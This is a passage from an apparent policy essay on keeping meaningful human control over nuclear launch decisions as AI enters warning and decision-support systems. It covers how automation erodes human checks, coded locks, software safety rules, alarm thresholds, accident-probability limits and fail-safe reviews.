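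In the worst case, adding seven more officers would reduce the failure rate by less than half a percentage point. Giving one of the original three a separate source of data would reduce it far more. If that officer still caught 80 per cent of false alarms when the display had misled the other two, only about 10 per cent of all false alarms would get through.

People who only verify codes don't count as reviewers in this calculation. An order prompted by a false warning still carries a correct code, so having more crews check it wouldn't reduce the number of false alarms that end in a launch.

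### How automation removes checkpoints

A state can lose most of its human checks without giving a machine the power to launch. Suppose a warning centre starts with the three independent officers above. It first merges two of their posts, because one display can show both satellite and radar data. A data link then sends the result directly to the national command centre, bypassing the third officer.

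One officer is left. Software begins to fill in the assessment, including the confidence level, and the officer edits it. The officer may think less carefully when reading a finished assessment than when writing one, so suppose they now catch 40 per cent of false alarms instead of 80. As the workload grows, the officer ends up only confirming that the form is complete, and catches 5 per cent of false alarms.

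| Arrangement | False alarms that get through |
|---|---|
| Three independent officers | 0.8% |
| Two posts merged | 4% |
| Direct link bypasses another officer | 20% |
| Software fills in the assessment | 60% |
| Officer only confirms it | 95% |

These figures are invented, and there is no public evidence that any state has gone through this sequence. But each step has an ordinary justification, such as reducing staff or saving a few seconds, and none of them changes who gives the launch order. After the last step, an official could still truthfully say that an officer approves every warning.

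The software might also raise fewer false alarms than the old equipment. With these numbers, though, it could raise only about 1/119 as many if it were to make up for the lost checks, since 95 per cent is about 119 times 0.8 per cent. A smaller loss of human checking would be much easier to offset.

Senior leaders may not know that the checks have weakened. Feaver told the senators that past reviews of nuclear command had found staff using "work-arounds" to avoid cumbersome procedures. This created uncertainties that higher authorities did not properly understand. A busy officer who approves every prefilled assessment is using such a work-around. Shanahan wants studies of AI in nuclear command to examine the interfaces between people and machines, especially where software supports decisions.

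The United States already tests whether an order would reach the weapons. Nautilus Institute's *Analysis of USSTRATCOM SI 526-01* describes tests that run from sending the message to releasing the weapon, including simulated Minuteman launches twice a year, but the performance figures are secret. Kehler's statement mentions frequent exercises that test people as well as equipment. A similar test of the warning system would introduce a realistic false alarm without telling the crews and count how many questioned it. Repeating the test after each change in staffing or software would show whether people still caught errors.

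### The case for fewer people and less discretion

Commanders have good reasons not to keep adding people to the launch process. The U.S. Department of Defense's *Nuclear Surety* states that a weapon must always detonate on its target when the president authorises it, and never otherwise. Feaver called this the "always/never dilemma", because measures that help meet one requirement can make the other harder to meet. If an enemy expected American officers to hesitate, it might think it could attack without facing retaliation.

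Extra people also take time. Three officers reviewing a warning in turn, at 40 seconds each, would use two of the three minutes Blair allows for the first report. Each additional person could also leak the alert, and an adversary who learned of it might prepare its own forces. The Air Force's safety rules require two people, but they also require units to keep the number who operate nuclear weapons to the minimum needed for the task.

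Officers can also wrongly reject real warnings, and no voting rule removes the trade-off between this error and letting false alarms through. If each of the three independent officers dismisses 5 per cent of real attacks and any one of them can block the report, about 14 per cent of real warnings would never reach the president. Requiring two of the three to agree before blocking a report would cut this to 0.7 per cent, but it would raise the share of false alarms that get through from 0.8 to 10.4 per cent.

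The most serious worry is that officers would disobey orders. Senator Marco Rubio warned at the hearing against "bunker lawyers" who would refuse any order they disliked. Kehler warned in his statement that conflicting signals could cause "confusion, or paralysis in the operating forces at a critical moment". If every launch officer could demand proof that the president was sane, the United States might be unable to retaliate, and an officer with a private political motive could make the same demand to avoid carrying out an order.

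These arguments are strong against giving launch crews a veto, but much weaker against giving warning officers time and separate evidence, because an officer who judges a radar track is not disobeying anyone. Feaver himself thought the best reforms would give people more time to deliberate and assess, as long as the weapons remained usable.

Warning officers also don't need the power to block a report. They could instead have a recognised way to pass on their doubts with every serious warning. No real attack would then go unreported, and a president who heard that one officer in three distrusted the satellite data would have a reason to wait for the radar.

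## Applying meaningful human control to nuclear use

An officer who can pass on doubts about a warning has more control than one who can only forward the warning. Since 2013, campaigners, diplomats and philosophers who work on autonomous weapons have argued about how much control is enough. Their standard is "meaningful human control", the phrase Pakistan applies to nuclear weapons. Campaigners devised it for machines that choose and attack targets, and parts of it don't fit an order to launch nuclear weapons well.

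### From a British campaign to two philosophical conditions

The U.S. Department of Defense directive requiring "appropriate levels of human judgment" dates from November 2012. Five months later, Article 36, a British organisation that campaigns for limits on weapons, proposed "meaningful human control" in *Killer Robots* (2013), a critique of British policy.

A British minister promised that weapon systems would "always be under human control". But in a 2011 paper, the Ministry of Defence called it "only a small technical step" to let an unmanned aircraft fire based on its own sensor data, and judged that this could be legal. Article 36 pointed out that someone always sets some limits on a machine's mission, so even a fully autonomous weapon is under human control in a weak sense. An automatic launch system could meet the nuclear pledges in the same weak sense, since the leader who switches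 it on also sets its limits.

Article 36 asked for meaningful human control "over individual attacks", with at least three requirements. Planners and operators need information about the target area, the reason for proposing each target, the objective, and the weapon's immediate and long-term effects. A person must take a positive action to start the attack. The people who assess the information and carry out the attack must be accountable for the result. In a later briefing, Article 36 (2015) added that control must be more than "a person pressing a button when instructed by a computer".

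In *Meaningful Human Control, Artificial Intelligence and Lethal Autonomous Weapons*, Roff and Moyes (2016) expanded the list for diplomats meeting in Geneva. They asked for predictable, reliable and transparent technology, accurate information for the user, timely human action with a chance to intervene, and accountability. They also argued that people exercise control before, during and after a war, so a check at the moment of firing is not enough.

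The Pentagon kept its own wording when it reissued the directive in January 2023. Human Rights Watch (2023) called this a missed opportunity to clarify which levels of judgment are appropriate. The rest of the directive, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (US Department of Defense, 2023), is more exact. A weapon must complete its attack within the time and area its commander intended, or else stop or request further input from an operator.

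In *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, the Delft University of Technology philosophers Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018) tried to supply the missing theory. They started from a theory of when people are morally responsible for their actions and derived two conditions that a system must meet to be under meaningful human control.

They call one condition tracking, which requires the system to respond to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and use it, and to the relevant facts around it. Suppose a president orders a strike to stop an invasion, and the invading army begins to withdraw before the launch. A command system that tracks the president's reason would let that news stop the strike. If the system launches anyway, it fails the condition, however carefully the president made the decision.

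Their other condition, tracing, requires that one can always trace the outcome back to at least one person who was involved in designing or operating the system and can fairly be held answerable. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven argue that someone who can't appreciate the system's real capabilities may lack meaningful control, even if their own deliberate action caused the outcome.

Neither tracking nor tracing requires a human in the loop, and both philosophers think that highly autonomous systems can remain under human control. This is a problem for nuclear weapons because one might trace an automatic launch to an engineer who understood the software well and accepted responsibility for it, yet no nuclear-armed state has promised its citizens that an engineer will decide whether to launch. Tracking and tracing are therefore better as additions to a human decision than as substitutes for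 one.

### How a nuclear order does on the usual tests

The lists can be condensed into five tests: knowledge of the target and its context, time to deliberate, understanding of the system, power to stop, and responsibility. The table applies them to two kinds of US order, one given minutes after a warning and one given after days of crisis.

| Test | Order minutes after a warning | Order after days of crisis |
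|---|---|---|
| Knowledge of target and context | Fails: the people who know cannot brief the president properly | Can pass, if staff update the plans |
| Time to deliberate | Fails or barely passes | Passes |
| Understanding of the system | Passes for the missile, doubtful for the warning | Passes for the missile, doubtful for AI-written intelligence |
| Power to stop | Passes before launch, fails after it | The same |
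| Responsibility | Passes for the order, weak for the advice | The same |

The knowledge test is hard to apply to nuclear use because it concerns individual attacks. Article 36 (2016) argues that the law of war requires a human to judge each attack on a specific military objective in the circumstances at the time. This reading relies on Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that the United States has not ratified. Article 36 feared that autonomous weapons would expand the idea of "an attack" from a local action to a whole campaign, so that one approval would cover many separate strikes.

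By 1961, without any AI, nuclear planners had drawn up the first US war plan, in which one order for the alert force already covered 725 targets. A president who divided Blair's seven minutes equally among them would have about 0.6 seconds for each.

The president arguably doesn't have to judge every target, because planners and lawyers have already done so, and Article 36 accepts that knowledge may come from many people. But it adds that "at some point", understanding of the objective, the technology and the surroundings must come together in one informed judgment. In the US system, planners know the targets, warning officers know the state of the sensors, and the president may know what the other side's leader said that morning. They have to combine this knowledge on the emergency conference call, where the STRATCOM commander has about a minute to brief the president. In a fast crisis,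 the system fails Article 36's test mainly because they can't share what they know in time.

The timing test also covers the age of the information, because Roff and Moyes require a person to act while information about the context is still relevant. In a launch on warning, the data on incoming missiles are seconds old, but the reasons for choosing a target may be a year old or more. A strike designed to destroy missiles in their silos might hit silos the enemy had just emptied.

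People understand the missile itself well, because engineers test it and it flies to a fixed place. Article 36 (2016) argues that, in similar surroundings, people have less control over a machine the longer it operates and the larger the area it covers, because more can happen that nobody foresaw. A ballistic missile flies for about half an hour towards known coordinates, whereas warning software monitors much of the Earth for years. By this reasoning, the software is much harder to control than the missile. Roff and Moyes also want designers to build for "the practical user and not for an ideal user in a lab", which for a strike briefing means a president with little time.

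People lose the power to stop a nuclear attack sooner than they do with many other weapons. A drone operator can call off an attack while the aircraft is circling. On Blair's timetable, the first missiles launch about five minutes after the president's choice, and nobody can recall them. The submarines start firing about thirteen minutes later, so an order to end the operation might still reach them. A president who learned at minute 24 that the warning was false could therefore prevent part of the attack, if the communications worked.

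Sole authority makes it easy to say who gave the order, but not who should answer for a false assessment that software produced. Responsibility may involve the company that trained the model, the official who accepted its error rate and the officer who passed on its output. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven warn that holding people responsible for things they did not really control can be unfair and hard to enforce in court.

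### Rules for weapons that leave out advice

Human Rights Watch (2016) explains that in arms control, meaningful human control means control over selecting and engaging targets, the "critical functions" of a weapon. In the US nuclear system, people perform both functions. According to Su and colleagues, STRATCOM and the regional commands nominate, vet and select the targets, and the defense secretary approves the plans. People also order and carry out the launch. A Minuteman missile is therefore not an autonomous weapon under the Pentagon's definition, and it would probably meet the standard that most diplomats have in mind.

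The main nuclear danger from AI lies in the advice that human decision-makers act on, which the US Department of Defense's directive on autonomous weapons does not cover. The directive excludes "autonomous or semi-autonomous systems that are not weapon systems", as well as unarmed platforms. Software that writes an attack assessment or ranks strike options would therefore fall outside it, as would a warning satellite. Senior officials must approve most autonomous weapons before development and again before fielding, but weapons that engage only targets an operator has selected do not need this approval.

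The Pentagon's general principles for AI do apply to advisory software. They require auditable methods and data sources and staff with an appropriate understanding of the technology, and they call for testing within a system's defined uses. But these requirements take up only a few sentences, while the duties for weapons run to many pages. Other rules for nuclear systems, some of them secret, may fill part of the gap.

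Governments publicly promise the most human control over nuclear weapons, but the most detailed American rules on autonomy do not cover the software most likely to influence a decision to use nuclear weapons. Su and colleagues note that the United States promises a human in the loop for nuclear weapons but only "appropriate" human judgment for advanced conventional ones. Sergei Karakaev, the commander of Russia's missile forces, said in December 2024 that nuclear weapons need "constant human attention" because of their power.

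In 2023 members of the US Congress borrowed from the weapons debate when they introduced a bill to ban the use of federal money for launching a nuclear weapon with an autonomous weapons system. The bill left the same gap, because it would stop a machine from launching by itself, but a program's output could still persuade a president to launch.

Secrecy is another difference, though one of degree. Roff and Moyes complained in 2016 that much of what governments knew about autonomous weapons was classified, which limited public debate about their design. But when armies use conventional weapons in war, journalists, courts and survivors can examine the results. Only a small group can examine a nuclear warning system, and no nuclear war has tested one.

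### Extending the standard to advisory software

Amoroso and colleagues propose "extended" meaningful human control, which also covers advice from software. They start from a 2021 International Committee of the Red Cross position that people should be able to judge whether an autonomous weapon will strike only lawful targets, and to intervene if necessary. The danger with advisory software is that it will distort what people believe. They therefore require that decision-makers be able to assess whether the system's reading of the sensor data is true, form a considered judgment about its recommendations, estimate the real effects of acting on them, and filter the information it provides.

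Amoroso and colleagues think a person in control of a weapon has three roles: to catch failures, to be accountable, and to act as a moral agent. They consider catching failures especially important for advisory software. They argue that a person who has no time to verify the software's output, or whose superiors discourage dissent, provides only a "procedural façade of control", even if that person makes the final decision.

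They propose three measures, starting with design. Screens should present results in a form people can interpret and leave out irrelevant detail. The system should warn users when they are likely to rely on it too much, and should slow the process down where the stakes are high. Slowing the process is awkward for launch on warning. If the design added two minutes before the president's choice, Blair's seven minutes would fall to five, because the missiles would still arrive at the same time. The delay would give people more time only if the state was willing to miss the deadline and retaliate later with its surviving forces.

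Amoroso and colleagues also want each state to define who is responsible for what, from design to use. In a warning centre, this would mean naming the official who set the detection threshold and the officer who accepted the software's reading. France's defence ethics committee has similarly recommended clear chains of responsibility for command, control and execution for military AI in general, whatever the AI does.

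Their third measure is training that teaches "reflective skepticism" as well as how to operate the equipment. It should correct habits such as selective adherence, in which people accept a machine's advice only when it agrees with what they already think. An officer who expected an attack, for instance, would believe a warning too easily. Training could help warning crews, who practise often, but it would not help a president who skips the exercises.

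Amoroso and colleagues would like a treaty to make these measures binding, and suggest raising the subject in the review process of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and at the summits on responsible military AI. They also want a study of where armed forces already use AI in ways that make human control difficult. Since relations between the major powers are poor, they propose national doctrine and military manuals as a second-best option. This seems more realistic, because a government could act alone, without waiting for negotiations that have so far produced no shared definition of human control.

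Their proposal is better than the nuclear pledges at describing what people should be able to do, but it doesn't set a minimum standard. It also refers to "decision-makers" without saying whether each of them needs all four abilities. No president could judge whether a radar reading was accurate. A workable version would let warning officers do that and ensure that their doubts reached the president.

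### Meaningful human command

In *Meaningful Human Command*, Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues (2026) argue that control is the wrong aim for modern forces. They say that meaningful human control assumes that machines have little autonomy and that people manage them in detail. They expect that as machines become more capable, people will move from controlling them to commanding them, much as an officer commands troops.

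Hepworth and colleagues rely on a distinction in Australian military doctrine between command and control. A commander has responsibility, authority and accountability, and must decide and lead. Control is narrower and mostly concerns carrying out orders. Under "mission command", which many Western armies follow at least officially, the commander explains the purpose, the end state and the acceptable risk, and trusts subordinates to choose how to proceed. Hepworth and colleagues want to adapt mission command to machines, though they find that machines only partly meet several of its principles.

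This may be sensible for conventional operations, since nobody can steer a hundred drones by hand. Applied to a nuclear launch, it would come close to Lowther and McGiffin's automatic mode, in which the president decides the purpose in advance and software judges when to launch. States have built their nuclear procedures to prevent missile officers from taking this kind of initiative.

Mission command also requires trust, which in the Australian doctrine depends on competence at the assigned task. Soldiers can earn trust in exercises and combat, but warning software has never been tested in a nuclear war.

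The idea of command is more useful for the work that comes before the launch order. A president will never control radar software but could command the people who set it up. For instance, the president could decide in peacetime how much evidence officers need before they report "high confidence", what risk of a false alarm is acceptable, and what each strike is supposed to achieve. An official could later check whether the president had made those decisions. On this view, command adds to control in these earlier stages but cannot replace control over the launch.

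### Is the phrase too vague to verify?

The most common objection to meaningful human control is that the term is unclear. Liu and Xu (2025), in *Human-controllable AI*, report that no definition is universally accepted and that the United States criticises the term as subjective. According to Su and colleagues, Russia considers any notion of "meaningful" control inappropriate. UNIDIR, the UN's disarmament research institute, noted that people who use the phrase may mean control over weapon systems, over their critical functions or over individual attacks. According to Hepworth and colleagues, the UN expert group on autonomous weapons has moved to "context-appropriate human judgement and control", which is no more exact.

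Article 36 (2016) replies to critics of the word "meaningful" that "appropriate", "effective", "sufficient" or "necessary" would be just as vague until states had agreed on the elements of control. A later analysis by Article 36 describes "meaningful human control" as a placeholder. Philosophers have also continued to develop the concept. In *Reasons for Meaningful Human Control*, Veluwenkamp (2022) set out to resolve an ambiguity in existing accounts and make them easier for designers to use.

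The reply is right that the American alternative is at least as vague as "meaningful human control". The law of war also uses terms that nobody can measure. It forbids attacks that would cause "excessive" harm to civilians, but as the advocacy group Article 36 observed in 2013, nobody can explain exactly when harm becomes excessive. Lawyers can still apply the rule by comparing cases and arguing about them.

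But lawyers can clarify a vague rule, as they do in the law of war, only if they can see how people apply it, and nuclear command is secret. If nobody defines meaningful human control, a government can also endorse it without changing anything. Its elements need to be specific enough for someone with access to check them.

### A definition for each stage

Human control over nuclear use can be meaningful only if people can exercise it at every stage from warning to execution. The table lists one proposed condition for each stage and a way to inspect it. The one-year limit is illustrative.

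| Stage | Condition | How an inspector could check it |
|---|---|---|
| Warning | The crew can read the sensor data behind an alert without the software that raised it | Replay recorded data with the software switched off and compare the crew's findings with the known answers |
| Assessment | An officer records a confidence level before seeing the software's rating | Compare the times in the system's log |
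| Options | A named official has confirmed each option's purpose, targets and expected deaths within the past year | Draw a random sample, check the dates and ask the official to explain the choices |
| Order | The leader's briefing includes waiting and not launching, and identifies the evidence still missing | Read the script and watch a recorded exercise |
| Execution | Nothing launches unless a crew acts, and a cancellation that arrives before the crew acts stops the launch | Send a cancellation during a simulated launch |

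The condition for assessment would also show whether officers influence the reports they sign. Suppose that officers first disagree with the software in 20 of 100 exercise alerts, and the software is wrong in 10 of those 20. If the officers then adopt its rating all 20 times, their judgment has made no difference. An inspector who saw only the final reports would find perfect agreement and might take it for a good sign. Recording a separate rating would use some of the three minutes available for the first report, but choosing between "no", "medium" and "high" need not take long once an officer has looked at the data.

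To check the options, an inspector could examine a random sample of target records. If one record in ten were out of date, a sample of 20 would include at least one outdated record about 88 per cent of the time (1 − 0.9²⁰). Asking the official to explain the choices matters as much as checking the date, because someone could sign a thousand records in an afternoon without considering each target.

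The US already simulates Minuteman launches twice a year, which gives it a starting point for the execution test. Testing the order is harder, because a good script doesn't guarantee that the president will listen to it, and an exercise with a stand-in shows only what the staff would do.

A state could meet all five conditions and still make a terrible decision. A crew might read the raw data and misjudge them, or a president might hear every alternative and still choose the largest strike. Meeting the conditions would show that people had the means to judge, and an inspection cannot establish more than that about human control.

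The state would almost certainly have to use its own inspectors. Su and colleagues mention an American fail-safe review of nuclear systems in 2022, and recommend that any such review consider failures of AI models. A government could publish the conditions and results without releasing its sensor data or targets. Its own legislators with the right clearances could confirm the results, but rival states could not.

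## Control built in beforehand and control exercised in the crisis

Designers decide, years before a crisis, whether a warning crew will be able to read the sensor data without the software. Control by design means the limits people set before a crisis on what a system can do, show or recommend. Control in the moment is a person's power to question, delay or refuse during the crisis. Designers have time to argue and test, but they don't know what the crisis will be about. The people on duty can see what is happening but have only minutes to respond, using the information and controls that the designers gave them.

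| Danger | What designers can do beforehand | What people can do at the time |
|---|---|---|
| A thief or rogue officer tries to fire a weapon | Fit a lock that needs a code the person lacks | Other crew members can refuse to take part |
| A software fault sends a launch command | Require a person to start every launch | Almost nothing, if the command goes straight to the missile |
| A false warning looks real | Provide sensors with different weaknesses | Compare the evidence, ask questions, wait |
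| A leader orders a rash strike | Little, because the leader's order releases the codes | Advisers can object and commanders can refuse an illegal order |
| The crisis is unlike any that planners imagined | Leave time and several options | Notice what is new and change the plan |

### Coded locks on weapons

The best-established form of control by design is the coded lock. A permissive action link is a device in or on a nuclear weapon system that prevents arming or launching until someone enters the right code. According to the U.S. Department of Defense, the crews of land-based missiles and missile submarines need a code from outside to launch, and bomber crews need one to use their weapons. The code arrives with the launch order, once the president has authorised it.

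Inside the warhead, two switches called stronglinks keep electrical energy away from the parts that would set it off. One lets energy through only after a person enters a coded signal of intent, which the weapon cannot store. The other usually does so when the warhead senses that it is following the expected flight path. Designers also include weaklinks, parts that the weapon needs to detonate but that fail before the stronglinks do, so a fire should disable the warhead before it can damage the switches. Before the warhead receives its enabling signals, the probability of a nuclear detonation must not exceed one in a billion over the warhead's lifetime in normal conditions, or one in a million per accident.

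These devices work even if everyone nearby is asleep, frightened or dead, and even if their designers didn't predict the particular accident. But a coded lock can't check why the code was sent, so if a president believes a false warning and orders a launch, the code will still open it.

### What software may not do

The U.S. Air Force's *Safety Design and Evaluation Criteria for Nuclear Weapon Systems* (1994) set minimum rules for software that helps to monitor, target, arm or launch nuclear weapons. Every critical command had to begin with an operator's manual input, and no single action, such as one keystroke, could start a critical function. Software could not alter its own instructions. If the computer detected a critical fault, it had to return to "a predictably safe state" and notify the operator, without changing the state of any weapon. Designers also had to rely as little as possible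 on written procedures. The Air Force has since issued new editions, and its engineers were rewriting the software criteria in June 2025, according to the U.S. Air Force's *DAF Weapons Safety Division Re-writes Nuclear Safety Design Criteria* (2025).

The rule about faults suits a launch computer better than AI warning software. A neural network can mistake a sunlit cloud for a missile while working normally, so it detects no fault and nothing triggers the safe state. A safe state is also harder to define for warning software. A launch computer that stops working is safe, but a warning system that goes blank in a crisis might make officers think an enemy had attacked it. A better design would display "no assessment" and give the crew the raw sensor data.

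States can also bar software from some functions. The workshop at the Federation of American Scientists led to a recommendation that launch authority be off limits to AI. *Assessing and Managing the Benefits and Risks of Artificial Intelligence*, from the Nuclear Threat Initiative, an American non-profit organisation, advises against using AI to launch automatic retaliation. Kimball goes further in his July 2026 remarks for the Arms Control Association, where he calls for "firebreaks", automatic stops that block any step towards nuclear use without human approval. He would also keep AI warning software physically disconnected from launch authority and bar AI from selecting nuclear targets, in war plans or during a war.

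Physically separating warning software from launch systems would prevent a software error from launching a missile directly. A person would have to relay the warning and could doubt it, but someone who believed a false warning would still pass it on. Barring AI from target selection could also have a drawback, since such software might identify targets that planners could spare. The case for barring software is therefore clearest for the launch itself, where a mistake could not be corrected later.

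### Where to set the alarm

In a hypothetical example of an alarm threshold, software scores each signal. Harmless signals score 0 on average, and missiles score 5. Both sets of scores follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, so some harmless signals score high and some missiles score low.

| Threshold | Missiles missed | False alarms per million harmless signals |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.1% | 22,750 |
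| 3 | 2.3% | 1,350 |
| 4 | 16% | 32 |

Lowering the threshold from 3 to 2 means missing far fewer missiles but getting about 17 times as many false alarms. Better software could reduce both errors by separating the two sets of scores more clearly. But with any given software, someone has to choose a threshold, and the choice depends on which error they think is worse.

A simple rule makes that judgment explicit. Let M be the harm from ignoring a real attack and F the harm from acting on a false alarm. Acting on the warning does less expected harm than ignoring it if the probability of an attack is above:

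F ÷ (F + M)

If officials think ignoring a real attack would be nine times as bad as acting on a false alarm, they should act once an attack is 10 per cent likely. If they think the reverse, they should wait until it is 90 per cent likely. No sensor can measure M or F. An engineer can calculate the table, but choosing a row means deciding how much risk of mistaken war a country will accept to avoid a surprise attack. A senior official who answers to the public should make that choice and put their name to it.

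The harm from a false alarm also depends on the response to it. A false alarm that only wakes an officer does little harm, but one that leads to a launch could kill millions. A state can therefore set a low threshold for alerting officers and a higher one for reporting an attack to the president, and leave the president to apply a much higher one before launching.

Fixing the thresholds beforehand stops frightened officers from lowering them in a crisis and flooding themselves with false alarms. But thresholds that engineers chose using peacetime signals may be wrong in a crisis, when armed forces behave differently. Chatham House considers this gap between peacetime and crisis data one of the main obstacles to using AI safely in nuclear decisions. One compromise would be to let a crew change a threshold only if a second person agreed and the system recorded the change. The system could also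 show the crew signals that fell just short of the threshold.

### Designing in more time

Force posture, the way a state deploys its weapons and plans to use them, also affects the thresholds. Under launch on warning, missing an attack may mean losing the missiles in their silos, so M is large and the state is under pressure to act on weaker evidence. A state that is confident its submarines can retaliate later loses less by waiting, so it can demand better evidence.

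Kimball wants nuclear-armed states to move away from plans for prompt retaliation. A slower posture would give the president more control in a crisis than faster software would, because it would leave time to use evidence as it came in.

A president could drop a written policy of waiting with one phone call. A physical change that made a missile take hours to prepare would be much harder to reverse in a panic, but it would also leave the missiles more exposed to a first strike, and leaders would have to accept that risk beforehand.

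### A limit on the probability of accidental launch

A state could set a maximum risk and let engineers decide how to stay below it, instead of listing what software may not do. In *Beyond Human-in-the-Loop* (War on the Rocks, December 2024), Saltini and Pan propose that states agree to keep the probability of an accidental nuclear launch below a set maximum, such as 1 in 10 million per year.

The idea comes from the regulation of nuclear power. American regulators used to prescribe safety features, such as several backup systems, without working out how likely each chain of failures was. A 1975 study began to estimate these probabilities. By 1986 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission had set a benchmark that the chance of a large release of radioactive material should be less than 1 in a million per year of reactor operation. To explain the approach, the commission gives the example of a regulator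 who could require a skydiver's parachute to open above 5,000 feet without specifying a rip-cord or an automatic device.

Saltini and Pan suggest estimating the risk of a launch with an event tree, a diagram that starts with a failure and shows what could happen next. Theirs starts with AI software generating false data about a threat. A backup system may correct the data, or officers may check them against the original source. If both safeguards fail, the false data lead to recommendations for a strike.

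With invented numbers, the software might report a false attack once in ten years. The backup fails to correct one such report in 100, officers miss one in 20 of those that remain, and the leader then orders a launch one time in ten. The yearly risk is:

0.1 × 0.01 × 0.05 × 0.1 = 0.000005, or 1 in 200,000

That is 50 times the limit. If the officers rely on the same data as the backup and miss half the errors that get past it, the risk rises to 1 in 20,000, or 500 times the limit.

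This method usefully treats a human check as a safeguard with a failure rate. An officer who approves every report is in the loop but fails every time, and the calculation would reflect that. However, "accidental" has to include a launch that a leader orders because of a false warning. If it covered only technical faults and unauthorised launches, a state could meet the limit while ignoring the danger in this example.

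Small yearly risks of an accidental launch also add up. If the risk is p each year and the years are independent, the probability of at least one accidental launch in 50 years is 1 − (1 − p)⁵⁰.

| Yearly risk in each state | One state over 50 years | Nine states over 50 years |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 39% | 99% |
| 0.01% | 0.5% | 4.4% |
| 1 in 10 million | 0.0005% | 0.0045% |

A risk of 1 per cent a year might sound tolerable to an official who serves for four years, but over 50 years it comes to about 39 per cent. The table assumes that every year is equally dangerous, which is unlikely. If the risk were 1 in 10 million in a calm year but 1 in 1,000 in a year of severe crisis, and one such year came every 50 years, the average annual risk would be about 1 in 50,000. Nearly all the risk would come from the crisis year, for which the designers have the least data.

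The proposal would not guarantee human control by itself, because an automatic launch system could meet the limit on paper while leaving no person to judge whether a strike was necessary. Saltini and Pan want the United States and China to add the limit to their promise of human control. They argue that bans on particular technologies are very hard to verify, but a rival could not easily verify a risk estimate either, because the failure rates behind it would be secret.

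Saltini and Pan accept that nobody may be able to estimate the risk with confidence, or that the lowest achievable risk may still be too high. They think the attempt would still be worthwhile because it would expose the weakness of bare promises of human control. That is a fair defence of doing the research but a weaker one of adopting a limit, because a government could choose optimistic failure rates and announce that it had met the limit.

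### How much tests can prove

Tests can replace some of the guesses in an event tree, but they cannot easily establish very small probabilities. If a system fails with probability p in each trial, the chance that it passes n independent trials without failing is (1 − p)ⁿ. The usual 95 per cent upper bound is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5 per cent:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3 ÷ n

After 300 trials without a failure, testers can claim with 95 per cent confidence only that the failure rate is below about 1 per cent. To claim that it is below one in a million, they need about three million trials without a failure. Software might process three million recorded signals in a few days, but human crews would need 114 years to run that many 20-minute exercises back to back.

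Saltini and Pan give an example with an even stricter limit. If a warning system faced ten situations a year that could cause a false alarm, and had no other safeguards, it would have to fail in no more than 1 in 100 million of them. Showing that a system meets this limit would take about 300 million trials.

The trials also have to resemble the situations in which people will use the system. Three million recordings of space launches would reveal little about how the software would perform in a war in which an enemy is jamming satellites. Three million variations of 100 old false alarms would be closer to 100 independent trials than to three million. Chatham House warns that there is little data from nuclear crises, and that a system trained on other kinds of crisis may misread the signals.

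The historical record gives only a loose upper limit on the risk of an accidental launch. Seventy-five years without one, treated as 75 independent trials, would show only that the risk was below about 4 per cent a year. NTI's *A Perfect Record* lists other difficulties in assessing an event that has never happened, including failures that nobody has thought of, subjective estimates and the role of human error.

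Nobody can run the three billion trials needed to confirm the one-in-a-billion requirement on a whole warhead, but engineers can test the safeguards separately and combine the results. If three safeguards fail independently and each passes 300 trials, the 1 per cent bounds on their failure rates multiply to roughly one in a million. Warhead designers can also draw on physics, for example by choosing a weaklink that fails at a lower temperature than the stronglink. Fewer such arguments are available for warning software, especially when the same model supplies the display, the backup and the officer's summary, because one error could then make all three wrong.

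### Fail-safe reviews

A nuclear fail-safe review examines how a state's weapons could go off or launch by accident, by mistake or without authorization, and what could prevent this. *Avoiding Nuclear War Through Nuclear Failsafe* (Andreasen, 2024) includes force posture and decision-making procedures in such a review, as well as weapon design. A reviewer might recommend a limit on the president's sole authority to order a launch, or a device that destroys a missile after a mistaken launch.

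Defense Secretary Dick Cheney set up the American review that reported in 1992, and former ambassador Jeane Kirkpatrick chaired it. Her committee asked whether the command system could prevent unauthorised use and still carry out a genuine order in time. It looked for weaknesses in nuclear command, considered coded devices for weapons at sea, and studied whether it should be possible to destroy every US nuclear weapon after launch. To stay independent, the committee heard from outside experts, took account of dissent and used red teams, which look for flaws in other people's work. In 1990, a panel advising the US Congress had wanted permanent red teams for nuclear weapons that could go directly to the defense and energy secretaries if designers ignored them.

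Andreasen credits the Kirkpatrick committee with more than 50 steps to prevent unauthorised, accidental or mistaken use. The result of one step is public. NTI's *Summary of the 1992 Final Report of the Federal Advisory Committee* (2026) describes how the Pentagon added coded control devices to its missile submarines by 1996 or 1997. Much of the committee's report is still secret, and little is known about what happened to the idea of destroying missiles in flight. The submarine devices show that a review can change hardware, but there is no comparable public evidence that the review improved how people judge warnings.

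Congress required another independent review, modelled on the first, in the defence authorisation act for 2022. The Biden administration undertook in its Nuclear Posture Review to commission the review, which was to cover weapons, NC3, and the systems for warning and attack assessment. The reviewers finished in 2024 and briefed Congress, according to NTI's *U.S. Nuclear Policies for a Safer World*. NTI had worked with Congress on the mandate and has since held workshops with officials and experts from China, France, Britain, India and Pakistan. A government can review its own forces without a treaty or anyone else's consent, so such reviews are practical while relations between nuclear powers are poor.

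In NTI's *AI Is Moving Into Nuclear Weapons Systems. Fail-Safe Reviews Are Critical* (September 2026), senior director Isabelle Williams calls for reviews that take account of AI. She identifies three assumptions behind earlier safety reviews that may no longer hold. The table pairs each assumption with a check that reviewers could carry out. The checks are illustrations, not NTI's proposals.

| Earlier assumption | Why AI may undermine it | A possible check |
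|---|---|---|
| Systems behave largely as their designers intended | A model that learned from data may react unexpectedly to a new situation | Feed it altered data and trace how its errors spread to other systems |
| Human judgment remains central | Leaders may rely on AI assessments, or need AI to keep up | Count how often officers reject false outputs in exercises |
| Engineers can test the technology adequately | Companies change their models quickly, and crisis data are scarce | Block updates until testers have repeated the trials |

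Williams would also look beyond the command system, because AI is already used in intelligence analysis, cyber operations, targeting and decision support. She points out that people who build advanced AI generally don't understand nuclear operations, and many nuclear operators don't understand advanced AI. A review team would need both kinds of expertise, and access to commercial suppliers as well as military sites.

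Reviews would have to be more frequent too. About 30 years passed between the two American reviews, but a software supplier can replace a model in months. An unpublished review also gives outsiders little reason to believe that the government has fixed the problems reviewers found. Writing for the Arms Control Association in September 2026, Kimball proposed that military officials report regularly on the AI they use in nuclear operations and that independent auditors check their practices.

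### Planning for a crisis nobody foresaw

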